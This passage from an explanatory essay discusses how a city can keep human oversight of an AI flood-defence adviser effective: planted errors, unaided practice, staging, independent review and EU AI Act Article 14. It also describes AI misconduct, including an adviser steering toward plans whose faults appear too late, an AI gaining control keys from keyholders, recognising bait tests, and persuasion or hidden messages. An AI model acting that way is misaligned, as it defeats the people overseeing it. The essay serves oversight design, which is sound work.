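This kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use the data to rate staff. Reviewers who know that the city times them can also game it by leaving a page open while they do something else. Planted errors are harder to game but test attention better than ability. An official can plant only the kinds of error that people understand, so a perfect score doesn't show that reviewers would notice a mistake beyond their knowledge.

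### Keeping the skill to review

Stephen Casner, Richard Geven, Matthias Recker and Jonathan Schooler tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for a 2014 paper. The pilots could still read the instruments and steer by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks usually left to automation, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. If flood engineering is similar, the engineers should spend more of their practice time diagnosing problems and comparing plans without the adviser, and less on routine calculation.

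Nobody knows how much practice is enough. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, if a person and an AI both have a skill of 0.8, the person has to do at least 89 percent of the work unaided to keep improving. An annual exercise would fall far short of that, although the model may be too pessimistic. Practice also makes the city's work slower and sometimes worse, and this loss grows as the adviser gets further ahead of the people it advises.

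Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, and between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They also recommend breaks and shorter shifts, which older evidence supports. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth found that people watching a dial for rare signals began to miss more of them within half an hour.

The case for alternating between assisted and unassisted work is weaker. The Polish colonoscopy doctors alternated, and their detection rate without AI still fell. Rotating the members of the flood committee might help because newcomers would not have spent years relying on the adviser. This would resemble a reset in Oberman's model, but the committee would also lose members who know the river.

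Reviewers also need a reason to object. Mitchell and colleagues would keep anyone who benefits from an approval out of the review and remove targets that reward volume. A council leader who has promised voters a barrier should therefore not decide whether its forecast is sound. The software company that told its developers to double their output of pull requests gave them a reason not to object.

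Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures. They do not estimate how much each would help, and they expect no single one to be enough. They point out that breaks, rotation, role separation and planted errors do not rely on tired reviewers noticing that they are tired.

### Limiting the damage from one decision

Even careful reviewers will approve some bad plans, so the city can also choose plans that do less damage if they fail. Instead of buying forty farms for upstream storage, it could pay the farmers for a five-year right to flood their fields. This might cost more per year, and the farmers could refuse to renew. But if the forecast proved wrong, the city could let the agreement end.

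A barrier is hard to reverse, but the city can build up to it in stages. Suppose one barrier design in ten is unsound, and a scale model costing 10 million would expose 60 percent of unsound designs before construction. If catching an unsound design saves 480 million, the test would save an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × 480 = 28.8 million. It would be worth its cost unless the chance of an unsound design fell below 3.5 percent.

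Staging a project helps only if the city gets the evidence before it spends the money. If the first real test of the foundations comes after the city has spent 300 million, the committee can abandon the barrier only by writing off that sum. An adviser that predicts when people will give up on a project may also favour plans whose faults appear after the last chance to stop, as Armstrong argued. The city's engineers should therefore set the stages themselves and decide which results would end the project.

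Independent review works best when the reviewers use different information. Two reviewers who each catch half of all errors will together catch 75 percent if their mistakes are unrelated. If both rely on the same AI to check, they may still catch only 50 percent. An AI critic from a different developer is therefore useful, although it may have learned the same mistakes from the same data.

The committee should also record the adviser's forecasts before it decides, including some it can check soon. It can't test a flood risk of 0.3 percent a year, but the same model of the estuary should predict next month's water levels. Suppose the adviser gives 20 ranges, each with a stated 90 percent chance of containing the measured level. If those chances are right, two measurements should fall outside their ranges on average. If the errors are also independent, six or more will fall outside in only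 about one in ninety such sets, so six misses would be a strong warning.

Accurate forecasts of ordinary tides are weaker evidence that the adviser can predict rare surges. The city should also keep the scores for its own use, because if a developer trained the adviser on them, the adviser would have a stake in which plans the committee chooses.

Restricting who may ask the adviser which questions guards against misuse by insiders and outsiders. The city could let any councillor compare flood plans but only named engineers ask which wall would fail first, and it could log every question. A commenter on *Superintelligence 15* compared shared control of a powerful AI to a nuclear trigger that several people must operate together. If each of two officials had an independent 5 percent chance of being willing to misuse the adviser, the chance that both were willing would be 0.25 percent. But the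 commenter doubted that anyone could know the keyholders were honest, and thought an AI that had gained partial control might get the remaining keys from the other keyholders.

These limits also slow down honest users. Anyone who can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts can easily evade them, so whoever reads the log has to look at sequences of questions.

### What Article 14 requires

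Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The article specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, so it covers high-risk advisers as well as agents. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

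Article 14 does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The list includes AI that protects the supply of water and electricity, but it doesn't mention flood defences, so the flood adviser might not be covered at all.

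Article 14's weakest point is that awareness of the bias probably does little to prevent it, given what Parasuraman and Manzey found about training and instructions. A provider could meet the duty more effectively with an interface that makes people decide before they see the advice, but the article does not prescribe a design or require providers to measure how many errors their users catch.

Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that the Act claims oversight works but neither gives evidence for this nor clearly defines what oversight requires. They distinguish control, which prevents a failure before or while it happens, from oversight, which usually reviews what has happened or sets policy. An engineer who can refuse to open a gate has control, while an auditor who studies last winter's decisions provides oversight. A person who merely approves a result the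 system has already determined may provide neither, an arrangement they call "a veneer of human oversight".

They do not think that every system needs a person in this position. Fuel-injection pumps act too quickly for human review, so engineers control them by setting strict limits in advance. But this method requires that engineers understand the system well and can list every situation in which the limits must apply. The city could limit how far a gate may move, but it could not list every way a fifty-year flood plan might go wrong.

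In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require. He also argued that requiring oversight makes governments more willing to use faulty algorithms, because a human's presence makes the algorithms seem acceptable and shifts responsibility onto that person. If the barrier fails, for instance, the city could blame the engineer who signed the report instead of asking why it trusted the forecast.

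Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could proceed. Planted errors could supply part of the evidence. Advice that nobody can check would have difficulty passing this test, so a strict version would stop a city from using a superior forecast on some of its most important decisions, which would be a real loss if the forecast is right. The city can still take ideas from such advice and have engineers test them by other means.

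### What each stage requires

While the adviser is less capable than the engineers, their ordinary review is usually enough if they have time for it and form their own view first. Limits on what users can ask are still necessary, because an adviser less capable than an expert can still greatly help someone who knows less. This is also the easiest time to start recording disagreements with the adviser and testing the engineers' attention, since they can still tell who was right.

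Once the adviser is as capable as the engineers, seniority is no longer a good reason to overrule it. The city then needs independent review to settle disagreements, and people who make different errors from the adviser become more valuable than people who are slightly more accurate. The engineers also need to practice without the adviser, because they will soon have little reason to do the work themselves.

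Once the adviser is better than an engineer, the engineer's general impression of a plan no longer justifies rejecting it. The city has to check specific claims through bids, calculations, scale models and AI critics. Rare or high-stakes decisions still need these checks, even if the adviser has a long record of correct answers. Staged execution and random testing are most useful at this point because they can catch errors that an expert would not suspect.

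If nobody can check the options, precautions that rely on human judgement all fail at once. Containment still prevents the adviser from acting directly, and choosing reversible steps still limits the loss if somebody notices the harm in time. Training the adviser to have no stake in the outcome becomes much more important. Capping how often people follow its advice limits what it can do through them, but a single irreversible decision can still do too much harm.

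For irreversible decisions, the city could consider only plans that its engineers can check. The earlier calculation with normally distributed values gives a rough estimate of how much value the city would give up. If the engineers checked 100 plans perfectly, the best would be worth about 2.5. Trusting the adviser's scores for 10,000 plans would yield about 2.7 if its errors were well behaved, but only 1.1 if one plan in a thousand contained a large hidden fault. The city would therefore give up about 0.2 to avoid a possible loss of 1.4. If its engineers could check only four plans, the best would be worth about 1.0, and the city would give up about 1.7.

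| Precaution | Failure it addresses | Main cost | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | The adviser acts directly or escapes | Less data and slower use | At no fixed stage, but it never prevents persuasion |
| Very short answers | Persuasion and hidden messages | No new plans or explanations | Better, uncheckable: a one-word answer can still mislead |
| Random tests of answers | Frequent errors or lies | Expert time | Better, uncheckable |
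| Bait | Disobedience | Some development time | As soon as the adviser can recognise a test |
| Several different advisers | Errors or lies by one of them | Extra systems to run | At any stage if they share a flaw |
| Deciding first | Drift toward the adviser's answer | Time; users dislike it | Equal, as grounds for overruling; better and uncheckable, as a warning |
| Adaptive withholding | Overreliance | Training cases and data on each user | Better, uncheckable: no known answers to learn from |
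| Planted bad options | Inattention | Wasted reviews and surveillance | Better, uncheckable, except as a test of attention |
| Unaided practice | Loss of skill | Slower and sometimes worse work | Better, uncheckable |
| Breaks and rotation | Fatigue and dependence | Less local knowledge | Better, uncheckable |
| Role separation | Reviewers who gain from approval | More staff | Better, uncheckable |
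| Independent review | Blind spots and conflicts of interest | Fees and delay | Better, uncheckable; earlier if reviewers use the same AI |
| Reversible steps and stages | Errors that appear after approval | Delay and weaker protection | At any stage if harm appears after the last chance to stop |
| Recorded forecasts | Trust without evidence | Record-keeping | At any stage for results that take decades |
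| Limits on who may ask what | Misuse | Delays for honest users | At any stage if the people who enforce them are dishonest |
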